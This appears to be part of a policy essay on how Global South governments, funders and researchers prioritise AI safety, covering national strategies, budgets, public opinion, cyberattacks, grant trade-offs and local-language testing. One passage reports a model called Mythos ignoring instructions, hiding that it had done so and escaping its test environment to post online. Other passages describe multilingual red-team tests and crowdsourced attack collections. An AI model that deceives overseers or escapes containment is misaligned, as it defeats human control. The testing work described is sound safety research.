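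Two readers assigned the scores, and the essay doesn't report how often they agreed. It uses an average of about three statements per government, all from occasions when AI was the main subject, and leaves out some texts because of language. Iluobe and Selvan didn't score any wealthy countries, so their results can't show that African governments care less about safety than European ones do. They say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the average African government probably does less on safety than these thirteen.

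Governments also tend to promise more in their strategies than they deliver. Seven of the thirteen strategies scored at least medium on safety, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states it measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different countries and measure different things.

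### Is safety a luxury?

Governments may treat AI safety as a luxury, something to pay for once people have electricity, clinics and schools. On this view, a health minister with a small budget who ignores AI risk is setting sensible priorities. The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu goes further and argues that Africa shouldn't discuss AI at all while it lacks ordinary access to electricity.

Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but disagree on two points. First, they argue that the most important AI risks for Africa are already present. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are happening now, and growing dependence on foreign technology will be hard to reverse. Second, they argue that governments don't face a fixed choice between safety and opportunity. Politics shapes how governments see that choice, and so do large technology companies, which influence officials' priorities.

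The first reply is right that waiting has a downside, but a harm that already exists can still matter less than malaria. Nobody has measured AI harm in Africa well enough to make that comparison. The reply is also less convincing when applied to runaway AI, the risk that African governments discuss least.

The second reply has some support. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025) describes a document handed out at a 2025 summit in Rwanda, during a session that Google co-sponsored. The document claimed that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Companies that sell AI have an interest in governments believing this. But the document shows only that companies were lobbying, and African leaders already had plenty of reasons to want growth.

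The strategy scores don't fit the luxury explanation well. If safety were a luxury, richer countries would give it more attention, yet Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire scored low while the poorer Ethiopia and Rwanda scored medium to high. But thirteen countries are too few to rule the explanation out.

Lack of influence may explain the silence on extreme risks better than lack of money does. Iluobe and Selvan cite a figure that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. It makes sense for officials to spend their time on things they can change. Zambia's government, for example, can order a ministry to fix its software, but it can't make a Californian company delay a model.

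Some safety work is also development work. If Kenya's health authority corrected the formula that overcharges poor households for insurance, more of them could afford care. Officials who think safety slows progress may be missing cheap ways to improve their own programmes.

### Brazil's budget

Brazil is much richer than most African countries, but it too puts very little of its AI plan into oversight, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out. The plan itself, *AI for the Good of All* (2025), from Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, divides 23 billion reais between six purposes for 2024 to 2028:

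| Purpose | Reais | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in business | 13.79 billion | 59.9% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 billion | 25.2% |
| AI in public services | 1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| Education and training | 1.15 billion | 5.0% |
| Projects with quick results | 435 million | 1.9% |
| Regulation and governance | 103 million | 0.4% |

Brazil's AI plan assigns 17 times as much money to putting AI into public services as to regulation and governance. The governance money has to cover impact studies, methods for assessing risk, a national centre for algorithmic transparency, an AI observatory and a bigger part in international talks. The ministry hopes Brazil will become the Global South's main spokesperson on AI governance.

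The 0.4% is a poor measure of how much Brazil cares about harm, because writing rules costs far less than building supercomputers. The 23 billion also includes credit and private investment, so it is not all government spending. Courts and existing regulators also have their own budgets. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) identifies Brazil as one of the few countries in the Global South with both clear frameworks and evidence that the government is carrying them out. For example, a handbook for Brazilian officials requires public disclosure of the AI systems the government uses. Only 13 countries in the Global South have any framework or initiative on such disclosure.

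The plan is more ambitious about sovereignty. It includes a national cloud for public data, language models in Portuguese and less reliance on imported hardware. It also recommends precautions in case other countries restrict Brazil's access to technology. Those precautions looked prudent a year later, when an American government order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Losing a system that hospitals depend on would cause serious harm, but few safety evaluations would count it.

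### The Kigali declaration

African governments jointly set out similar aims in April 2025 at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 countries as signatories, plus the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and other partners that promotes digital technology. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was in conflict with Rwanda, is not on the list. Okolo counts 49 signatory countries, not 52.

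The signatories promised AI education at every level, shared African datasets, regional data centres and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They also announced a $60 billion fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money, but the declaration names no contributors and gives no date. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation supported the launch, so even this statement of African priorities had some foreign backing.

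The declaration says less about harm. It calls for safeguards to protect privacy, dignity and rights, and endorses an African scientific panel that would promote research on AI's risks as well as its opportunities. It does not mention elections or disinformation, and its signatories did not promise independent audits of government systems.

The declaration also endorsed an Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa's board formally established that November, according to the press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). Wiaterek and colleagues had urged the council to convene a working group on safety and security, and then create a permanent task force. These steps would be a fairly cheap way to add what the declaration leaves out.

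Okolo is sceptical of the hype in Kigali but sees a possible benefit even if AI disappoints. Data centres need reliable electricity and good internet connections, and governments that provide these for AI could also improve clinics and schools. But seeking AI investment could distract governments from providing these basics directly.

### What the public and professionals think

Governments that favour adopting AI have some public support. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 countries with the consultancy KPMG for *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The difference remained after they accounted for age and education.

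Their respondents in emerging economies may be unusually well connected, since 80% said they used AI regularly. Their survey included India, where *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. The latter, a Pew Research Center survey, covered 25 countries and used face-to-face interviews in ten of them, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil.

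Public opinion varies widely across the Global South. In Brazil, 48% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, close to the 50% in the United States. The share was 31% in Kenya, 24% in Nigeria and 19% in India. People who trust AI may also want rules for it. Across all countries in the KPMG survey, 64% worried that AI content and bots were manipulating elections, and 87% wanted laws against AI misinformation.

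In a newer poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies, slightly more than a third put AI among their biggest worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The figure combines all 15 countries, so it doesn't show how worried Nigerians or Brazilians are.

Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and practitioners in law, education and journalism across 24 countries for *Building LLMs?*. Those in the Global South tended to use language models for more ambitious tasks and to describe their effects as positive, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious. Popken and Raman attribute the greater optimism in the Global South partly to need, because the models fill gaps where there are too few lawyers, teachers or journalists.

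That is a good reason to want AI, but it also makes its mistakes more harmful. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice to somebody who has no lawyer, nobody else is likely to correct it. Access is also uneven, and in parts of Mexico a whole school may have one computer. The interviews can't show how common these views are, and several of the examples come from three wealthy countries, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None of the AI companies that Popken and Raman spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

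The Pew survey also asked whether people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the share with some or a lot of trust:

| Country surveyed | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
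| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |

Nigerians trusted all three foreign powers far more than their own government. Such answers partly reflect general feelings about each country rather than knowledge of its AI rules, but they still give reason to doubt that a government in the Global South represents its citizens' views on AI.

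### Governments that gain from neglect

Governments have little reason to welcome audits of their own problematic uses of AI. Experts were able to examine the face recognition system in Buenos Aires and uncover its misuse because two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, had challenged it in court. In Salta, in northern Argentina, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires had to use the published method to reconstruct a system that predicted teenage pregnancies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the researchers found contaminated training data and a biased database.

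These cases don't prove that officials intended harm. They may keep a system closed to protect children's records or to avoid embarrassment. But the effect on people the system treats wrongly is the same whatever the motive, and with weaker courts, the misuse in Buenos Aires might never have been discovered.

Elections give governments a stronger motive to leave some AI harms unaddressed. A ruling party that runs a covert online network, as Bangladesh's Awami League did before the 2024 vote, has little reason to fund software that detects such networks. The same problem exists outside the Global South, as Fidesz showed in Hungary, but fragile democracies have fewer independent institutions that could do the detection instead.

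A government can also care a lot about some deepfakes and ignore others. Iluobe and Selvan note that deepfakes are more politically visible because they often hurt politicians directly. A strategy that covers disinformation at length may therefore do more to protect ministers from critics than to protect voters from ministers' own disinformation. The safety scores don't capture this difference because they measure how much attention a government gives to risk, not whom it intends to protect.

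Data Privacy Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* compares declarations on AI governance by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online. It identifies a divide over whether governments should lead international decisions on AI or share them with companies and civil society. Poorer governments have a fair reason to prefer talks between states, because each state has a seat, while open forums favour organisations that can afford to send staff. But talks between states leave out the groups most likely to bring up a government's own surveillance.

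### China's offer

China has designed its AI diplomacy around what these governments ask for. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposed barriers to the technology. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released capable models that anyone can download and adapt.

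Much of the appeal is practical, because the governments that met in Kigali wanted skills, data and computing power. An offer to cooperate on these is more useful to them than an invitation to study the dangers of models they can't build. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if a foreign government later restricts access. The 2023 initiative also addresses safety, calling for testing AI risks and keeping AI under human control.

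Public opinion makes China's offer easier to accept in some countries. In the Pew survey, Indonesians, South Africans, Mexicans and Argentines were more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI, while Indians strongly preferred the United States.

Some governments probably also like a partner that asks few questions about how they use AI at home, which is a drawback for their citizens. Relying on Chinese technology may also replace one dependence with another, though less so with a downloaded model than with a service that runs in China.

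Governments can work with both China and the West on AI. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes that Britain coordinates, and Kenyans trust the United States and China almost equally on AI. A government in Kenya's position can use a Chinese model, take part in Western-led tests of it, and bargain with both sides for better terms.

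## Is it right to put extreme risks first?

Few governments in the Global South have asked for more work on extreme risks, but its funders believe it protects those countries too. They are probably right about cyberattacks, which have already damaged several poorer countries. Their case is harder to judge for human extinction, because informed people disagree widely about how likely it is. Even if the present priorities save the most lives, they may be unfair to the people who wait longest for protection.

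### The case for preventing catastrophe first

Abungu has made the case for African concern about advanced AI more than once. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, discuss systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

- AI could do the work that companies now send to countries with cheap labour.
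- Armies and rebel groups could get AI weapons from foreign sponsors, much as Sudan's warring factions reportedly get drones.
- Autocrats could watch and threaten their critics cheaply, with systems less likely than soldiers to refuse an order or stage a coup.
- Chatbots could manipulate people who trust technology more and have had less schooling.
- Western values built into the models could crowd out other cultures.
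- AI that pursued the wrong goals could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone.

Some of these predictions have better support than others. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that ChatGPT has so far displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than in poorer ones. Employment in developing countries has even grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. That could change as AI improves, and the report warns that outsourced jobs in customer service and transcription are at risk. The point about schooling relies on research into who believes misinformation, which may not predict who would be swayed by a chatbot.

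The evidence for the last danger has grown since 2024, when Abungu and colleagues could cite minor misbehaviour, such as a program that won a game by exploiting glitches. The World Bank describes tests in which Mythos, an Anthropic model highly skilled at hacking, ignored instructions and hid that it had done so. The model also escaped its restricted test environment, reached the internet and posted about its escape there.

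The paper gives better reasons for caring about advanced AI than for how funders now spend their money. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons would not stop a president from using it to spy on the opposition, nor would it protect a call centre in Manila. Most of the first five dangers depend heavily on local conditions, such as weak courts and frequent wars, so stronger local institutions would help too. The claim that poor countries would suffer most also can't apply to extinction, which would kill everyone.

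Defenders of present priorities have a good reason to work near the companies. As the World Bank points out, a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, and most developing countries can't realistically build their own soon. Safeguards applied where a model is developed protect users in every country, whereas people could get around a national ban with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model might be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want Southern governments to form coalitions that press the companies and Western governments over how these models are developed.

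Safety work should reach the developers, but that is no reason for people who live near them to choose which dangers matter. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tests for a joint exercise without being based near the developers. Safeguards are also less reliable for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

Defenders also point out how little the world spends on safety compared with building AI. The World Bank reports that the largest American AI infrastructure companies are on course to spend more than the GDP of many countries. Even the billions that safety funders may soon give are small beside that. But audits of welfare systems get far less than safety work does, so the comparison doesn't show that extreme risks should come before present harm. It better supports making the companies pay for work on both.

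### Cyberattacks on poorer countries

In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack government agencies in Mexico. According to the World Bank, they stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. They also took voter records, which could help someone send false voting information to people in closely contested districts.

A cyberattack can disrupt a whole country. In 2022 criminals locked Costa Rican government data and demanded a ransom, and the government declared a national emergency. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* reports that a 2025 attack on Morocco's social security fund exposed the personal and financial details of nearly two million people. Both attacks happened before Mythos existed, which shows how much damage hackers can do without it. AI can now cut the time needed to find an unknown flaw and write code to exploit it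 from days to minutes.

Poor countries are somewhat protected from cyberattacks because fewer of their services are online. But they are moving services online quickly, and many have nobody to call when an attack succeeds. Rich countries usually rely on incident response teams, which detect attacks, limit the damage and help victims recover. High-income countries have more than 500 of these teams, while only six low-income countries have one that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association.

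People often misquote these figures. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, compared 500 teams with six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the six are countries, and some may have several teams. A low-income country may also have a team that hasn't joined the association.

The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so roughly three-quarters of them have no team in the association. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* reports a similar estimate, that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team. Neither figure covers middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and Nigeria, where most people in the Global South live.

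Governments can close some of this gap without waiting for an AI company. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Sierra Leone. A team in Sierra Leone would be useful against ordinary fraud even if the worst forecasts about AI proved wrong, so both sides of the argument over priorities have reason to pay for it.

### Who got to use Mythos for defence?

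In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Fortune (2026) named nine of the first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and all nine are American companies. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too.

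In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic did not list the countries, but the Financial Times named 14, which Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats. Eight are in Western Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America, and only India is not a high-income country. At least two countries remain unnamed, so Africa, Latin America and other lower-income countries may not be entirely excluded.

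People in Lagos can benefit from the programme even if no Nigerian organisation takes part. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Mythos found previously unknown flaws in Linux and in every major web browser tested, including browsers that Nigerians use. Most of the new partners also provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. Limiting access also has a safety benefit, since every additional user gives criminals another chance to get hold of the model.

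But a repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. A country with no response team will probably be slower to act. The programme may also miss software that a ministry built for its own use, such as a tax or benefits system.

Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It makes sense to start with software that so many people depend on. But Costa Rica has only about five million people, so hackers could shut down its whole government without affecting nearly that many. Anthropic has not described 100 million as a requirement, but any programme that gives priority to attacks affecting the most people will tend to reach small countries late.

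Access also depended on the American government. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the preview version. Two weeks after the order, officials allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*. If the EU's agency can suddenly lose access, an African response team could not count on keeping it.

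Anthropic widened the offer in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. This could help poorer countries a good deal, because their governments also use open-source software and don't need Anthropic's approval to install the repaired versions.

### The case against

Critics reply that present harms, unlike catastrophe, are certain. The essay *Big bang, low bar*, which defends attention to existential risk, quotes a Nature editorial that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Kenya, for example, a faulty formula already sets health insurance premiums that some poor households can't afford.

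Work on present harms has a practical advantage because people can check whether it succeeded. If Kenya corrected its formula, researchers could count how many more households were able to pay. But researchers may never know whether a particular grant prevented a pandemic, and a funder that can't see its failures may repeat them for years.

The harm certainly exists, but nobody has measured its total size, and an audit may change nothing if officials suppress the report. People also have good reason to spend money protecting against dangers that will probably never happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

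Another objection is that the people affected had no say. Okolo (2026) argues in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* that international competition, foreign aid and global narratives increasingly shape African AI. The objection is fair when a foreign donor promotes welfare software, but it applies equally to frontier models, because no company asked Malawians whether it should build systems that might one day endanger them. It therefore supports giving Malawians more influence over both kinds of work, and they might not choose to put present harm first.

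Disagreement over how likely extreme risks are is what most weakens the case for putting them first. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Some writers think the danger is far greater. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) critically examines two works from 2025 that, by his account, treat humanity's destruction or obsolescence within a decade as almost certain. Both rely on AI rapidly improving itself, becoming far more intelligent than people, and then turning out to have lethal goals.

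The final estimate for a chain like this is very sensitive to opinions about each step. If one person gives each of the three steps a 50% chance, assuming the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If another person gives each step 10%, the chance is 0.1%, which is 125 times lower. We can't tell from experience which estimate is closer, because none of the three steps has happened yet.

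A funder who rejects the extinction scenario may still have good reason to work on cyberattacks and engineered diseases, since neither requires an AI with goals of its own. Researchers with ties to the Global South disagree about the extinction scenario. El Louadi, who works in Tunis, doubts it, but Abungu and colleagues, several of whom work with the same African research programme, take it seriously.

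### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi tested one form of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They planned the analysis in advance and recruited 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

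In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. In other comparisons, concern about immediate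 harms rose or stayed the same.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make Americans forget about bias and job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. The experiments also included nobody from the Global South, where people may hear about AI from different sources. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

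The result doesn't establish how funders behave, because a person can rate both extinction and biased software eight out of ten, but a foundation can spend the same million dollars only once. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to a budget decision, but their published analysis of distraction uses the ratings. Unlike ordinary survey participants, many funders have studied the subject for years and have already decided which risks to address, so five headlines would be unlikely to change their minds.

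A better test would follow foundations over time to see whether those that started funding extreme-risk work cut their grants for present harm. It would also have to estimate what they would have funded otherwise. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for AI safety, it might send the money to malaria prevention instead of welfare audits. That could save many lives in Africa without reducing harm from AI.

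People who worry about extinction may even gain from attention to present harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI rules. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. A campaigner who wants strict rules for frontier models may therefore do better by starting with harms that voters recognise.

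### Comparing two grants

Funders often compare problems by how much harm they cause, how much a grant could reduce that harm, and how much others already spend on them. Existing funding matters because the first groups in a field can usually take the easiest opportunities.

Suppose a funder who counts deaths over ten years has $1 million and two proposals. One would improve safeguards against an AI-assisted pandemic, and the other would audit welfare and health insurance systems in poorer countries. All the numbers below are invented.

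| | Pandemic safeguards | Welfare audits |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the harm happens | 100 million | 5,000 |
| Chance that it happens | 1% | 100% |
| Share prevented by doubling the field's funding | 10% | 20% |
| Existing funding | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Deaths prevented by another $1 million | 100 | 50 |

For the pandemic grant, a 1% chance of 100 million deaths is an expected 1 million deaths. Doubling the field's funding would prevent a tenth of them, or 100,000. $1 million pays for a thousandth of that doubling, so the grant prevents about 100 deaths on average. For the audits, doubling the funding would prevent 1,000 deaths, and $1 million pays for a twentieth of that doubling, so it prevents 50.

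If the chance of the pandemic is 1%, the pandemic grant does more good than the audits, although its field has fifty times as much money. Below 0.5%, the audits do more good. At 0.1%, the grant prevents only 10 deaths and the audits are far better. Serious people's estimates of the chance can differ a hundredfold, so two careful funders could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

Other assumptions can reverse the order too. If the world spent only $5 million on such audits, another $1 million would prevent 200 deaths. A funder can check that spending figure by adding up grants, but has no similar way to check the chance of an unprecedented pandemic. The order also depends on which harms are counted. This calculation includes only deaths, so it leaves out the debts and hunger of people who wrongly lose a benefit, most of whom survive.

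Some defenders would also count everyone who might live in the future. If the harm were extinction, this could add trillions of lives, and even a tiny probability of extinction would then favour the grant against catastrophe. Abungu and colleagues find concern for future generations in the traditions of many Southern communities, so it is not peculiar to rich countries. But with numbers that large, almost no evidence about welfare systems could change the answer, which is a reason to distrust the method as a guide to spending.

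### What the sum leaves out

Fairness would still matter if everyone agreed on how many deaths each grant would prevent. Two grants that would each prevent 50 deaths could still differ in fairness, because a government owes a remedy to people harmed by its own software, however many others the same money could save elsewhere.

Abungu and colleagues write that mass deaths are bad anywhere but "particularly unjust" when technology that mainly benefits the Global North causes them in the South. On this view, people in poor countries would bear a danger that others created for profit, so fairness is also a reason to prevent catastrophe and does not automatically favour focusing on present harms.

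Fairness also affects who should pay. A philanthropist with $1 million may reasonably look for the grant that saves the most lives. A company that builds a dangerous model, or a ministry that buys a faulty one, should pay to fix it even if the money could do more good elsewhere. If companies and ministries met these obligations, donors would have less need to choose between funding work on extreme risks and work on other AI harms.

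People harmed by AI often have no other remedy, so a donor who cares about fairness might reserve part of a budget for them and divide the rest by comparing expected deaths. With the first set of numbers, every $1 million moved from pandemic safeguards to audits would mean 50 more expected deaths. A donor who thinks that only the number of lives matters will reject that trade-off, while one who thinks that people have a right to a remedy may accept it for at least part of the money.

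The calculation can also be unfair because of what researchers have chosen to measure. Well-funded teams estimate extreme risks, but a funder has to guess how many people in poorer countries are wrongly excluded by automated systems, and may leave that number out.

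## How could poorer countries gather their own evidence of harm?

Foreign institutes collect little information about how many people in poorer countries are harmed by faulty AI systems, so researchers and campaigners in the Global South have proposed ways to collect it themselves. Much of this work would be cheap by the standards of AI safety, but they would still need permission to inspect the systems and publish the results.

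### An African institute

Orembo wants the African Union to run a regional safety institute that would test imported models in African languages and conditions. Few of Africa's 54 countries have enough specialists for their own institute, and there wouldn't be enough money for one in each country. At the existing institutes' average budget of $10 million, 54 institutes would cost $540 million. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that all dedicated funding for AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year.

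*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 white paper by 25 researchers, includes a similar institute in a five-point plan:

1. Governments would write human rights protections into their AI rules and give affected communities a say in how the state uses AI.
2. An African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models, study regional risks, and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
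3. Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach people about AI and its dangers.
4. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging apps and radio, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. An AU forum would meet every year for at least ten years, report on AI safety across the continent, and bargain with technology companies for all 55 members.

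The white paper doesn't estimate the plan's cost. The forum is probably the easiest part, because the AU's 2024 strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security. African governments might also win concessions by bargaining together that none could get alone. The institute would be harder to build, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

Some parts of the plan already exist. The University of Cape Town's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025) describes the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the university runs with the Global Center on AI Governance. According to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the hub is working with community organisations to build a register of AI harms to women and girls, which is a major part of its work. The hub gathers evidence and trains people, but it does much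 less than the testing institute in the plan would.

The ILINA Program, the African research group Abungu belongs to, mostly publishes policy papers. In one from 2024, Chege questioned whether the AU's strategy contained concrete safety proposals. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* cites that paper and agrees that the strategy contains little about technical measures, such as detecting misinformation.

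Several bodies could do the same work. Wiaterek and colleagues proposed a task force for the Africa AI Council. The AU has an advisory group on AI, peace and security, whose aims include countering AI disinformation, according to the Institute for Security Studies. iAfrica reports that ACTS, a research centre in Nairobi, is planning an institute that would hold annual AI safety summits. Wiaterek and Abungu helped write both the task force proposal and the five-point plan, so these proposals compete less than they seem to. But the continent has too few specialists to staff every proposed body.

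A regional institute would also have no power over national ministries. It could show that a model misreads Amharic, but it couldn't make Kenya's health authority disclose how it calculates premiums. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) recommends national oversight bodies, partly because people experience AI's harms locally. Thirty-six African countries already have data protection laws, so some have a regulator that could demand records. Those regulators could get access for the regional institute's testers.

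### The Global South network

Civil society groups have also organised across continents, launching the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Its fifteen members include Digital Futures Lab and Karya in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, Derechos Digitales in Chile and the Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia. The AI lab of Cognizant, an American technology company, is also a member.

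Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes the network's plans for its first year. Members would build multilingual tests, write guidelines for governments that buy AI, and check whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers. They would also study AI's effects on jobs and classify gender harms for a new incident database.

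At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what local testers might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could fail to detect that a woman is in labour. A midwife who speaks the language would think to test for that.

A Digital Futures Lab newsletter mentions one of the network's early outputs, a submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The submission is advocacy, so the planned tests and database will be a better measure of whether the network can produce evidence.

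Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at IIT Madras in India helped found the network, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete. Data Privacy Brasil's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) illustrates the problem, as it shows another coalition, the Global South Alliance, asking the UN dialogue to prioritise funding for multilingual evaluations, local tests, independent audits and regional testing facilities. A shared public list of tests would cost little and let a group in Lagos see whether one in Delhi had already tested a model.

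### Tests by people who speak the language

The Singapore-led joint test in ten languages shows how much work such testing takes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, though some translations were incomplete. Singapore ran the prompts on two models and sent the answers to the other institutes, whose staff judged whether each answer was acceptable. If every prompt is translated, there are 1,398 answers per language, which one person could read in about 47 hours at two minutes each.

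Testers should read each response to the end, because in Kiswahili and several other languages the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Translated prompts had flaws, such as English names in the middle of a sentence in another language. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

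Several groups now write tests in local languages from the start. *LSR* (2026) provides harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, phrased as a native speaker might phrase them. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) uses questions from local experts to build conversations in ten African languages. In Asia, MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) announced a test of culturally specific risks, with a first release planned for summer 2026.

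The largest African effort was a competition in which GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone networks, and Zindi, a data science platform, invited people to make AI models misbehave in African languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers kept 4,216 after removing duplicates and attacks that didn't work reliably. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* dates the start to March 2026 and the release to 29 July, so the project took about five months.

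The collection is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often models fail, because the organisers kept only the attacks that succeeded. A third of the tests are in Swahili and only 3.2%, or about 135, are in Akan. GSMA describes using AI judges to score the attacks and doesn't mention human judges. Adan and colleagues report that in the July 2025 joint test of AI agents, automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili speakers should therefore recheck a sample before developers rely on the results.

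Testers don't always need a company's permission to test a model. Anyone can download the two open models used in the Singapore-led exercise, and Singapore put the prompts and scoring methods online. An African university with enough computing power could repeat the test. But it couldn't do the same for a closed model before release, when a finding could still delay the launch.

### Audits as a condition of funding

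Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to stop funding AI systems that won't be independently evaluated. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated money for AI in development, and as far as the two researchers know, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's rules on environmental and social risk, which shaped many dam and road projects, don't mention AI.

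They propose five conditions for a grant, loan or purchase:

- An independent evaluator examines the system from design through use. The work is more thorough for systems with more power over people, and the project's own budget covers it.
- The evaluator measures what happens to people as well as how the model performs, with help from the communities affected.
- The funder adds AI risk to the checks it already makes on applicants and projects.
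- The contract guarantees publication before anyone knows the findings.
- The funder spends on open tools that other projects can reuse with any supplier's model.

The publication condition matters because a rule that required only audits could produce more reports that the public never sees. Like the child protection audit, Eticas's audit of how a Latin American employment service matched more than 25,000 registered job seekers with vacancies was never published.

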